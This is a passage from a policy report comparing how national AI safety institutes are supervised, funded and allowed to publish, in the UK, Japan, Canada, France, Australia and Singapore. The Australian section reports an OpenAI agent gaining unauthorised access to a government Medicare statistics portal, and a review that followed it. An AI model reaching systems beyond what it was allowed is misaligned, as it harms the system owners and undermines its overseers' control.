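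The move may still change the balance, because the Cabinet Office does not depend on the technology industry for its standing in Whitehall as DSIT did, and it works closely with the security agencies. But there is no longer a separate Secretary of State who might object if Prime Minister Burnham's office wanted to delay a report. Ball also reported doubts about how much of AI policy Narayan would oversee from day to day. On 30 November, four months after the move, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

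That same day, Prime Minister Burnham read aloud to a parliamentary committee parts of a letter that the institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, had sent him on 29 November (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They believed, while remaining highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there was no reliable proof that these would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

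The Prime Minister's Office published the full text of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) online that afternoon. Few government scientists get such a hearing, and the message was unwelcome to anyone promoting rapid adoption. But the letter is weaker evidence of the institute's freedom to publish than it seems, because Burnham had already decided to make AI the top priority of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and he used the letter to support four principles he was announcing that day. Publication of a letter that contradicted him would be a better test of that freedom.

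### Proposals for a statute

Ministers promised the institute more independence while it was still in DSIT. In November 2024 Kyle said that a coming AI bill would make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. The government then postponed the bill repeatedly. The campaign group ControlAI wanted to go further and make the institute an independent regulator under DSIT, with power to enforce safety standards. It argued that ministers had already promised a statutory body in their response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Because the institute is no longer in DSIT, ControlAI's proposal would now need a different parent department.

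Parliament's committees took up the question in the autumn of 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. The committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain, in the words of Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Its 20 recommendations included duties on developers as well as on the organisations that use their systems, and the government had two months to respond, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

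The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked more directly at the institute. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then current representatives of four developers, and finally the institute and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to see models, mandatory incident reporting and any power to halt a release.

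The committee praised the institute's work but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety. It argued that a government answerable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable, rather than scientists alone. A law along these lines could give the institute a right to see companies' models while leaving it under a minister's control.

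Other reformers would add to the institute's promotional duties. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for paying customers. The government has estimated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would support the firms with its free testing software and help the government decide what to require of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. It would also give the institute a stake in the growth of one part of the AI industry, something it has mostly avoided so far.

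The government has moved towards legislation without committing to a statute for the institute. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to improve reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. One of Burnham's four principles in November was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the laboratories. He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a bill. In early December 2026 the institute still had no statute, no legal right to see a model and no protection against being moved again.

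## Japan's institute and its ties to the industry ministry

The Japan AI Safety Institute is housed in an older public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) oversees. Japan's government would have to amend a law even to add another supervising ministry for the institute, whereas Andy Burnham moved Britain's institute to another department without a vote in Parliament. Before the Fukushima accident, METI both promoted nuclear power and oversaw Japan's nuclear safety agency.

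### One host agency, twelve ministries

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked for an institute in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening it, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). IPA was a practical choice to host the institute. Its security centre already handled information about AI, the institute's first secretary-general, Kenji Hiramoto, told a seminar audience (Hiramoto 2024, *当日寄せられたご質問と回答*).

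IPA, which hosts the institute, has changed its English name to the Innovation Platform Agency. In August 2025 it also gained the task of investing in chips and AI and guaranteeing debts in those fields, according to a presentation by one of its executives (Matano (2026), in *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*). IPA could therefore come to own part of a company whose AI system the institute tests, which would be a more direct conflict of interest than a minister's general wish for growth.

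METI has shared supervision of IPA with the Digital Agency since April 2025. The institute sits under a council of 12 ministries and agencies, including the police and the defence and health ministries, along with five research and technology organisations. AISI Japan's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), the institute's official profile, says the Cabinet Office leads this council, which sets government policy on AI safety. The Cabinet Office coordinates policy across ministries for the prime minister.

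The council's first meeting lasted 35 minutes. Its minutes, the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024), list 22 people, only one of them from METI. Sanae Takaichi, then the science minister and now Prime Minister, gave the opening remarks.

A steering committee does most of the detailed supervision. The institute's director chairs it, and ministry officials sit on it. Under the rules in AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), the committee meets about once a month and a smaller group meets about once a week. METI is therefore one of many participants when the government discusses policy, but it has a much larger role in running the organization that hosts the institute.

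### Who holds the levers

The institute has no statute of its own, but IPA does, so the Cabinet Office can't become a co-supervisor without a change in the law. That requirement protects the existing chain of command more than it protects the institute, which the government created by instruction and could presumably reorganise the same way.

Under Japan's general law on agencies like IPA, the responsible minister appoints the head, sets the agency's medium-term goals and assesses its performance. The head appoints the staff. The industry minister therefore has indirect power over the institute's leadership, but there is no public sign that a minister has used it to remove anyone. Akiko Murakami became director when the institute opened and still held the post in July 2026, having served under three prime ministers.

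Murakami is also chief data officer at the insurance group Sompo. An insurer mainly uses AI rather than building frontier models, so this is a milder conflict of interest than a job at an AI developer would be. A director with another career may also worry less about displeasing a minister. But holding both jobs leaves little time to argue with ministries over a difficult project.

The institute's hiring plans depend heavily on other ministries. In early 2026 the Cabinet Office asked them to lend 13 officials for one or two years each. Five would work on guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, and three on security. These officials would then return to ministries that want companies to adopt AI, so they might not want a reputation for obstruction. Japan's new nuclear regulator has a rule against such returns, but the Cabinet Office's plan for the AI institute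 has no such rule.

It is less clear who approves the institute's publications. The steering committee's rules contain no clause on approving reports. Ministries learn about the institute's plans and results through the committee and the council, so they have a chance to object, but there is no public record of a ministry stopping a report.

Prime Minister Takaichi combined safety and investment in her dealings with Anthropic. On 29 October 2025, the institute and the company signed a memorandum on sharing evaluation methods, developing tests and exchanging views about future technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi the same day. According to the Cabinet Office, she thanked Anthropic for working with the institute and said she hoped for further investment, such as a development base in Japan. British ministers had made similar deals covering both safety and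 investment, but in Japan the Prime Minister made the request herself.

### The AI law and the cabinet headquarters

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law mainly promotes AI research and use. A summary shared by Japan's foreign press centre (FPCJ, 2025) describes AI as a foundation for economic development and lists international competitiveness among the law's basic principles. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the law sets no fines for those that refuse. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance and advice.

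The law did not give the institute any powers. Officials have instead connected it to the law through policy, in a sequence described by a Cabinet Office official (Saito (2026), in *AISIへの期待*):

1. The government issues general guidance on the proper use of AI under Article 13.
2. The institute evaluates AI models using that guidance and other guidelines.
3. The government draws on the evaluations when it investigates risks under Article 16.
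4. Ministries revise their guidelines in light of the results.

This gives the institute, which can't give orders, a useful way to get its findings into the guidelines. However, the guidelines are mostly voluntary, so a developer could still ignore a finding that had passed through all four steps.

The law also created the AI Strategy Headquarters, a cabinet-level body that the Prime Minister chairs. In December 2025 Takaichi used it to tell the AI minister, Kimi Onoda, and the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, to expand the institute to 200 people, a size she compared with that of Britain's institute. In the same instructions, she told Akazawa to develop a Japanese foundation model for robots and other machines, a kind of AI the institute plans to evaluate. Akazawa's ministry was therefore responsible both for the model and for the organization hosting the institute that might test it.

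By mid-2026 the Cabinet Office was taking a larger role. Its *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), a draft of the second national AI plan, gives it the lead role in strengthening the institute, with support from METI and the communications ministry. The draft calls for active evaluation of advanced models to prevent threats to national security. It also assigns the institute to assess AI models' cyber capabilities as part of a government-wide cybersecurity programme. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the drafters had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind.

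The ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed in December 2025 that the Cabinet Office become a formal co-supervisor and share the cost with METI. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office listed the proposal as something to study that spring. The institute's 1 July profile still named only METI and the Digital Agency as IPA's supervisors.

### More money, with targets attached

The institute started small, with 25 or 26 staff in July 2024, according to *AI 規制について* (Hiramoto, 2024). By April 2026 it had 31, including people who also had jobs at IPA or RIKEN, a national research institute. The Cabinet Office planned to expand it to 60 during fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. The plan gave no date for Takaichi's target of 200.

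The institute's budget has grown much faster than its staff. It received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, about $2.5 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used. For fiscal 2025 the government provided 23 times as much, ¥8.8 billion, or about $59 million. But supplementary budgets are one-off additions, so the institute can't count on the same amount every year, which makes it harder to offer researchers permanent jobs.

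METI's project plan *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) shows the Cabinet Office transferring some of the institute's funds to METI, which passes them to IPA as a grant. IPA then pays private companies to do much of the work. METI can therefore influence how the institute spends money that comes from another part of government.

METI's stated aim for this project is to increase private investment in AI. Its targets are:

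- one guide to developing and using recent AI systems
- one tool for checking the risks of those systems
- three datasets for training and evaluating trustworthy AI
- one evaluation program
- a scheme for certifying AI systems

The institute could meet all of these targets without testing any frontier models. The targets cover the kind of easily counted task that, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, crowds out other work. They are also the clearest evidence of METI's influence on the institute's work.

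In its plan, METI, the industry ministry, complained that the institute had too few people and too little money, and warned that Japan was poorly prepared for incidents involving advanced AI. METI seems to want a stronger institute whose main job is to make companies comfortable with AI.

### Guides, but no reports on frontier models

The institute's best-known publications are a guide to evaluating AI safety, which covers what developers should consider, and a guide to red teaming, which explains how to plan and carry out test attacks to find a system's weaknesses. The institute has also published guides to data quality, responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. It compared Japan's AI guidelines for business with the American risk management framework to show companies where the two overlap.

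The institute also has working groups on healthcare and robotics, and on data quality and certification across industries, in which companies take part alongside officials and specialists. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system may well find this work more useful than a frontier model's score on a hacking test. The institute's profile argues that guidance and test results from specialists lead to "greater social acceptance of AI", which justifies safety work as a way to promote AI.

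That profile lists no report on a named frontier model among the institute's outputs. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office said that the institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations as its foreign counterparts did, and had produced only guides for companies. The institute had not checked models for back doors or examined whether they might deliberately malfunction or manipulate users' opinions.

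Japan's research institutes have relevant expertise. AISI Japan (2025) lists projects that include automated red teaming at the National Institute of Informatics and research on adversarial attacks at RIKEN. But the Cabinet Office found that AISI Japan wasn't directing this research and mostly used whatever its partners produced. AISI Japan had also recently begun to hire private firms. NEC and others built a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful content, and AISI Japan released it under its own name.

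The institute has probably come closest to testing models itself through its work with other countries. It leads the international network's work on joint testing. *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について* (2025), a conference paper by members of the project, describes this work as covering several languages and cybersecurity. Testing in several languages is valuable because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Japanese. But a shared exercise doesn't replace a report on a single product, such as the one the British institute published about GPT-5.5.

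### How much METI explains

The Cabinet Office blamed the lack of testing on shortages of staff and money, an explanation that is partly convincing. By its own figures, the American institute had only about 30 people in 2024, when it helped test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. But it had about $10 million, four times what the Japanese institute received from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. Some of the Japanese institute's 31 staff also had other jobs, and the institute had no dedicated computing facilities for testing.

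Limited access to models is a weaker explanation. The published summary of the Anthropic memorandum includes no promise of access to unreleased models, which would explain why the institute has published no pre-release tests. But with enough staff and computing power, the institute could have tested open-weight models and bought ordinary access to others, as the American centre did.

National policy probably explains more. Japan relies mainly on voluntary guidelines, and a government that wants companies to regulate themselves needs to tell them how. The Japanese government is also worried about slow adoption. Saito presented figures showing that 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI in 2024, compared with 70% in the United States. Private AI investment in Japan was $0.93 billion, less than a hundredth of the American total. Given this, an official in almost any ministry might ask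 for guides that reassure cautious companies.

The Cabinet Office has proposed that the institute's purpose be to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, which closely fits this policy. Under that proposal, the institute's three missions would be to spread good AI products, make Japan's AI industry more competitive, and prevent harm to the public and to national security. The first two are promotional, so this is a combined mandate. The ruling party has proposed that the Cabinet Office share supervision of the institute with METI, but the Cabinet Office's own proposal suggests that shared supervision would not free the institute from promotional work.

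Takaichi has encouraged both sides of this mandate. On 9 November 2026 she told a meeting hosted by France that advanced AI was creating security problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026)). Later that month, her government was preparing to declare that Japan aimed to be the leading AI nation after the United States and China (*Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026)). It planned to include this goal in its national security documents, so moving the institute to a security agency might not remove the pressure to promote AI.

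American and British ministers both moved their evaluators away from bias, but METI's 2026 project includes tests for bias and misinformation. The Cabinet Office also wants the institute to help investigate discrimination in hiring and education. An economic ministry can evidently fund this work when the government considers it part of making AI trustworthy.

Nobody can yet judge whether METI would let the institute publish an embarrassing finding about an important company, because the institute has published so few findings about products. The new funding should make this easier to test. The plan for fiscal 2026 to 2028 includes model-evaluation facilities and assessments of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. If the institute has those facilities and 100 staff by 2028 but still publishes only guides, a shortage of resources will no longer be a good explanation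 for the lack of product findings.

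## Parent departments in Canada, France, Australia and Singapore

Canada, France, Australia and Singapore each set up an AI evaluator without passing a law for it, but with different structures. Canada sends much of its research to outside scientists, while France has a federation of organisations overseen by two parent bodies. Australia created an ordinary branch of its industry department, and Singapore gave the evaluation work to a university. In all four countries, a body responsible for economic growth has at least partial control.

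### Canada: research at arm's length

Canada set aside C$50 million for AI safety in its April 2024 budget and launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute that November. According to Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, the federal innovation department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, leads the institute. The National Research Council, a government research agency, runs a programme that the government directs, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, runs another programme. The institute shares the initials CAISI with the American centre, a separate body that adopted them in June 2025.

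The Government of Canada (2025) describes the CIFAR programme as "investigator-led", meaning that scientists propose the questions, which makes several of the control levers harder for a minister to use. If a professor with a CIFAR grant finds that a popular model is easy to jailbreak, the innovation minister can't edit the paper or give the professor another task. The minister has more control over the National Research Council, which belongs to the same group of federal bodies as the innovation department.

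But the department still decides how much money the programme gets, and a funder can steer research by choosing which subjects to invite applications on. A professor whose grant runs out can keep publishing but may have to dismiss the assistants who ran the experiments. The department moved some of its safety research to CIFAR, but CIFAR also wants Canadian AI to flourish. As The Logic noted at the launch, CIFAR already ran Canada's national AI strategy, which is meant to build up the country's AI research and talent.

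The government's reasons for having the institute are partly economic. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers facing questions in Parliament, called safety "critical to building public trust in AI systems". The 2025 announcement added that trust would foster innovation. British ministers had made the same argument in 2023.

So far the most visible output is research funding. The CIFAR programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). In February 2026 CIFAR committed another C$1 million to four Canadian projects within the Alignment Project, the British institute's fund for outside researchers. Each project can receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*), which would pay for a small team. Some Canadian safety money therefore follows an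 agenda that a foreign evaluator helped to set, so a Canadian minister would probably find it harder to redirect.

The institute's mandate also includes testing models. When it opened, officials had not decided which risks to test for or whether to seek access to models before their release, a senior official told The Logic. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's description of the institute, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, mentions fraud and impersonation using synthetic content, and systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight.

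Arm's-length funding suits a three-year study of how to align a model but is a poor fit for pre-deployment evaluation. A developer would have to lend its unreleased product to university researchers who want to publish, and the freedom that protects those researchers from the minister gives the developer a reason to refuse. Canada could leave the open research with CIFAR and run confidential tests at the National Research Council, but then the most sensitive findings would come from the part of the institute that the government directs.

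### France: two parents with different missions

Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, announced France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, known as INESIA, on 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It has no legal existence of its own. INESIA is a federation of four public bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
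- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms

Two offices lead the INESIA federation, according to LNE (2025): the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the Prime Minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, the part of the economy ministry that supports business. INESIA also has support from France 2030, a public investment plan for industry and technology. Among INESIA's members, ANSSI belongs to the defence secretariat, and PEReN depends on the enterprise directorate for its administration.

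Having two parent departments might protect an evaluator, because one can object when the other interferes. It could also give each a veto. For example, if each department would independently agree to publish 80% of awkward findings, the public would see 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8) when both must agree, and 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) when either can release a finding alone. INESIA has no statute to settle which rule applies.

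The parent departments' decisions would not really be independent, since the Prime Minister has authority over both. A defence secretariat also has its own reasons to keep quiet about a model's weaknesses. The French arrangement may therefore improve the choice of tests more than the publication of results. The secretariat has good reason to insist on a cyberattack test that a business directorate might put off, but neither office has an obvious interest in telling the public how a French model performed.

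That could become a real difficulty, because France has a leading AI developer, Mistral, and the state's investment bank owns part of it. The government also emphasises promoting AI in its own account of INESIA. The dossier *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) presents the institute as a way to create trust, within a plan to make France an AI power. Chappaz, quoted by Indiplomacy, hoped it would let everyone "use AI in confidence". From 2023 to 2025, the state put €1.1 billion into a phase of its AI strategy aimed at spreading the technology through the economy.

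INESIA's members have a lot of experience. LNE, for example, has tested AI for more than 15 years and has completed over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems. Most of this work predates INESIA, so it shows the expertise the federation can draw on rather than what the federation has added. LNE also sells testing to companies, which makes it better at practical measurement but gives it a commercial reason to keep those companies satisfied.

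INESIA's own output is harder to find. French specialists took part in the international network's joint tests in 2025, including one on how well models' safeguards work in different languages. The federated structure suited this work, since Inria and LNE could contribute people without waiting for INESIA to hire any. But every member has another main job, so if INESIA published nothing for a year, it would be hard to say who was responsible.

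The structure does make the expertise durable, because the laboratories would remain if a prime minister dissolved INESIA, whereas closing the American centre could scatter its staff. France also has less need for a powerful national evaluator than the other countries here, because the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models.

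### Australia: a branch of the industry department

Australia's AI Safety Institute is the clearest example of an evaluator inside an economic ministry, and released government briefs show much of the planning. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced it on 25 November 2025. In their release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they promised to keep Australians safe, then turned immediately to investment, productivity and living standards.

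The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of briefs released under freedom-of-information law, describes a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. Officials told ministers that the announcement would coincide with an event on AI in industry held by the Australian Industry Group, a business association. This shows that they had a business audience in mind, though there is nothing improper in that.

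The institute's head is a general manager in the lowest of the public service's three senior executive grades, according to the department's job advertisement, *General Manager AI Safety Institute*. The head of the division cleared the briefs on the institute's creation before they went to ministers. A general manager who wanted to warn the minister about a model would normally have to go through the division head, who is also responsible for other technology policy.

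The department received A$29.8 million for the institute over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year after that. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, gave a slightly lower four-year figure and asked whether it was enough. Britain had allocated its institute around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review, more than 15 times as much. But Australia's funding continues after the first four years, which is better than Japan's reliance on supplementary budgets.

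The institute has four teams. One tracks new risks and harms, one tests advanced systems, one advises agencies and regulators, and one manages relations with the rest of the public sector. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers in November 2025 that staff join under ordinary public-service rules, including those on conflicts of interest. These rules offer some protection from company influence, but ordinary public-service pay will limit whom the institute can hire.

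Under the publication plan in the briefs, the National AI Centre, a part of the department that helps businesses adopt AI, was to be "the primary channel" for passing the institute's insights to industry and the public. Officials said the centre already had the contacts and the means to reach them. But its job is to turn findings into guidance, so a finding about one company's product could easily become general advice on using AI carefully, even if nobody tried to suppress it.

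By July 2026 Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, headed the institute. Conroy told a forum in Sydney that it would study immediate harms, especially to vulnerable people, as well as the dangers of frontier models. According to Weatherall, it was working with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on what happens when AI agents interact without supervision. It was also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on AI alignment.

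The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute mentions memoranda with frontier developers and joint tests with other countries. These tests covered methods for testing models, safety in different languages, and AI agents that might leak data or help with fraud and cyberattacks. The department had expected its own frontier testing to be ready by 30 April 2026. By July, Charlton was calling the institute "a national testing capability", but the institute seems not to have published its own report on a named frontier model, which is unsurprising for a body less than a year old.

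Meanwhile the Prime Minister's department was taking a larger role in AI policy. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up an Office of AI there, as AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reported. The office was to coordinate the response to AI's opportunities and problems, according to The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026).

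In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and OpenAI took months to tell the government. Albanese's department began a review in September, and the institute, the Office of AI and the country's signals intelligence agency were among the bodies that took part, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The industry department did not lead the review.

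The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the incident's immediate effects on government systems mattered less than what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. Officials were slow to consider the wider implications because their procedures, designed for malicious hackers, had not helped them recognise something new. The review said the government should consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour, with deadlines. It also argued that companies had market incentives to move quickly and that regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety.

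To bring the government closer to the companies, the reviewers also suggested staff exchanges with frontier developers, and said Australia should keep encouraging those developers to set up research, training and safety work in the country, in order to "maximise leverage" with them. A local office gives the government a contact at the company and perhaps something to threaten. But the company can also threaten to close the office, which may give it leverage over a minister who wants to keep the research jobs.

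On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a regulator with power to impose large penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the planned law would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents to the government quickly. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, described the standards as applying to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia.

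This was a considerable change from a year earlier, when the government's National AI Plan made the institute, which has no statutory powers, a central part of its approach to regulation. An incident in which nobody died led to new powers after years of discussion had failed to. Fatal incidents had the same effect on the regulation of oil platforms and aircraft.

White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with the institute on technical oversight. This could put the institute in much the same position as the wildlife agencies that commented on American dams, because a body with real power would have to hear its findings. Much depends on the bill. If the independent evaluators are private firms, the institute could end up checking their methods or doing very little. The regulator will also need a parent department.

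### Singapore: a university host and a government sponsor

The staff of Singapore's AI safety institute work at Nanyang Technological University. The university had hosted the Digital Trust Centre since 2022, and on 22 May 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gave the centre the role of national AI safety institute (Nanyang Technological University, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

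IMDA both regulates and promotes telecommunications and media. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* describes the agency's work as fostering growth "in concert with progressive regulations". According to TechNode Global, IMDA also supports MERaLiON, a language model that a national research body developed for Southeast Asian languages. IMDA therefore has a stake in at least one model that the institute might reasonably test.

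A university host makes direct orders less likely, because researchers there build careers on publications and the opinion of other scientists, and a civil servant can't transfer them to another office. IMDA still has strong influence because it helps fund the centre and chose it for the role, and it could presumably choose another. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes the institute's work on AI safety as a partnership with IMDA, so the two also share an agenda. Unlike Canada, where the innovation department kept the institute and sent research outside, Singapore placed the institute itself outside and kept a government partner for it.

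IMDA and the National Research Foundation began funding the centre before it took on its AI safety role. They provided S$50 million from October 2022, when its main subjects included privacy protection and digital identity. EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* reported that the government also wanted it to develop local talent and businesses. Weatherall put the institute's budget at around A$11 million a year. The whole grant would come to roughly that much a year if the centre spent it over five years, so the amount for AI safety is probably smaller.

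The Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* lists growing Singapore's trust-technology industry among the centre's aims. This is an unusual promotional duty because trust technology includes the tools people use to check and protect AI systems. A ministry that promotes AI models may want to hear that they are safe, whereas a centre that promotes testing tools benefits if people believe there is plenty left to test. The centre might exaggerate a danger more readily than hide one, particularly if a local company's product could fix it.

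According to the Digital Trust Centre, the institute's initial subjects were testing, safe model design, checks on AI-generated content, and governance. The institute was also to give the government scientific advice on AI rules. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* mentioned talks with the American and British institutes about joint research and training.

The joint tests are Singapore's most important output so far. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, while Britain led on cyberattacks. Data leaks and fraud are fitting subjects for a small country that depends heavily on banking and online public services.

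IMDA has also tested models itself. In late 2024 it ran a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, and it published a report in February 2025. American and British ministers were about to steer their evaluators away from bias. IMDA, which promotes the digital economy, tested for it apparently because businesses in the region need models that don't offend their customers.

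### Seven countries compared

The institutes in Canada, France, Australia and Singapore have different legal forms, but their output is fairly similar. They fund research, join international tests and help to write guidance. Unlike the British institute, none of them regularly publishes detailed reports on named frontier models. This suggests that the choice between a university, a federation and a departmental branch may not make a large difference to publication, though the Australian institute is still very new.

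Small budgets explain only part of this, as with Japan. Canada's C$50 million covers five years, and the Canadian, Australian and Singaporean bodies each have at most roughly US$5 million to US$8 million a year. But the American institute had little more when it helped publish its 2024 reports. Access may matter more, because companies have the strongest reasons to lend unreleased models to the country that regulates their exports and to the institute with the most experienced testers. These bodies could still test released models despite small budgets and limited access.

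The table lists who holds each power in late 2026. No evaluator listed has its own statute or a legal right to see an unreleased model.

| Evaluator and parent | Legal basis | Head | Budget | Hiring and pay | Tasks | Publication | Agreements with developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US:** Commerce, through NIST | Commerce Secretary's decision | Secretary can appoint and dismiss; White House has intervened | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | General federal rules | Secretary's remit and White House orders | White House reportedly halted reports in June 2026; those on Chinese models resumed | Voluntary; Secretary's directives shaped new terms |
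| **UK:** Cabinet Office, until July 2026 the technology department | Ministers' decision | Civil servants without fixed terms | About £66 million a year | Special allowance on top of civil service pay | Published agenda within ministers' remit | No legal protection, but regular reports on named models | Voluntary; interrupted for 17 days in 2026 |
| **Japan:** IPA, under the industry ministry and Digital Agency | Government instruction; host has a statute | Industry minister appoints the head of IPA | ¥8.8 billion for fiscal 2025, not guaranteed to recur | Many staff on loan or with second jobs | Council of ministries; industry ministry sets project targets | Mostly guides; approval rules unclear | Memorandum with Anthropic on methods |
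| **Canada:** innovation department | Government decision | Department leads | C$50 million over five years | Government scientists and outside researchers | Government directs one programme; scientists propose the other | Outside researchers can publish; department controls its own reports | Pre-release testing undecided at launch |
| **France:** defence secretariat and enterprise directorate | Federation without legal existence | Two offices lead; each member has its own head | Members' resources and France 2030 support | Members employ the staff | Two lead offices | Unclear who can stop a joint report | Unclear |
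| **Australia:** industry department | Ministers' decision | Departmental official in the lowest senior grade | A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year | Ordinary public-service rules | Department's three objectives | Mainly through the National AI Centre | Memoranda; compulsory independent evaluation planned |
| **Singapore:** university centre, with IMDA as sponsor | IMDA's designation | University post | Part of a S$50 million grant | University | Shared with IMDA | Academic publication and joint reports | Unclear |

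## How to detect a ministry's influence on research and publications

The seven evaluators have different parents, but they also have different budgets, governments and access to models. A simple comparison of their records therefore can't show what the parents contributed. A ministry's influence is the difference between what its evaluator does and what the evaluator would have done under another parent:

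influence = Y(actual parent) − Y(alternative parent)

Y can be anything countable, such as the number of reports on American models in a year. Suppose the American centre publishes two under Commerce and would have published five under the Energy Department. Commerce's influence is then −3 compared with Energy. If the centre would have published none under the Defense Department, Commerce's influence compared with Defense is +2. Anyone who thinks a ministry has silenced its evaluator should therefore be ready to name a ministry under which it would have published more.

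On this definition, an order doesn't always count as the ministry's influence. Trump's "Super Intelligence" order would have renamed the centre whichever department housed it, so Commerce had no influence on the name. A ministry can also have a large influence without giving any orders, if staff drop projects they expect the minister to dislike.

Researchers can only estimate what the evaluator would have done under a different parent body. They first need to consider what else could have caused a gap in its work.

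### Five other explanations

A change of government affects every department, so if a new president caused the centre to drop a topic, AI teams in the energy and health departments should have dropped it at about the same time.

Security agencies have narrower concerns. They would want to withhold details that help attackers, whatever the developer's nationality, but they have little reason to object to a report on biased hiring software.

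Developers' consent rights should matter mainly for models they lend to an evaluator. If those rights fully explained why some reports go unpublished, the evaluator would still publish reports on models it had downloaded or bought access to.

A tight budget should lead an evaluator to cut expensive work first, so it is a poor explanation for dropping a cheap test while keeping a costly one.

Scientific priorities are harder to rule out as the reason an institute changed its research, because the whole field may be moving. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. An institute that moved staff from interpretability to jailbreaks in those years may have been following the field. This explanation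 is weaker for an institute that dropped fairness, which stayed near 40% of papers on AI ethics.

These patterns overlap. If testers find that an unreleased American model is very good at hacking, the developer, the security agencies and a ministry that promotes American AI may all prefer to keep the result private.

### Sorting publications by topic

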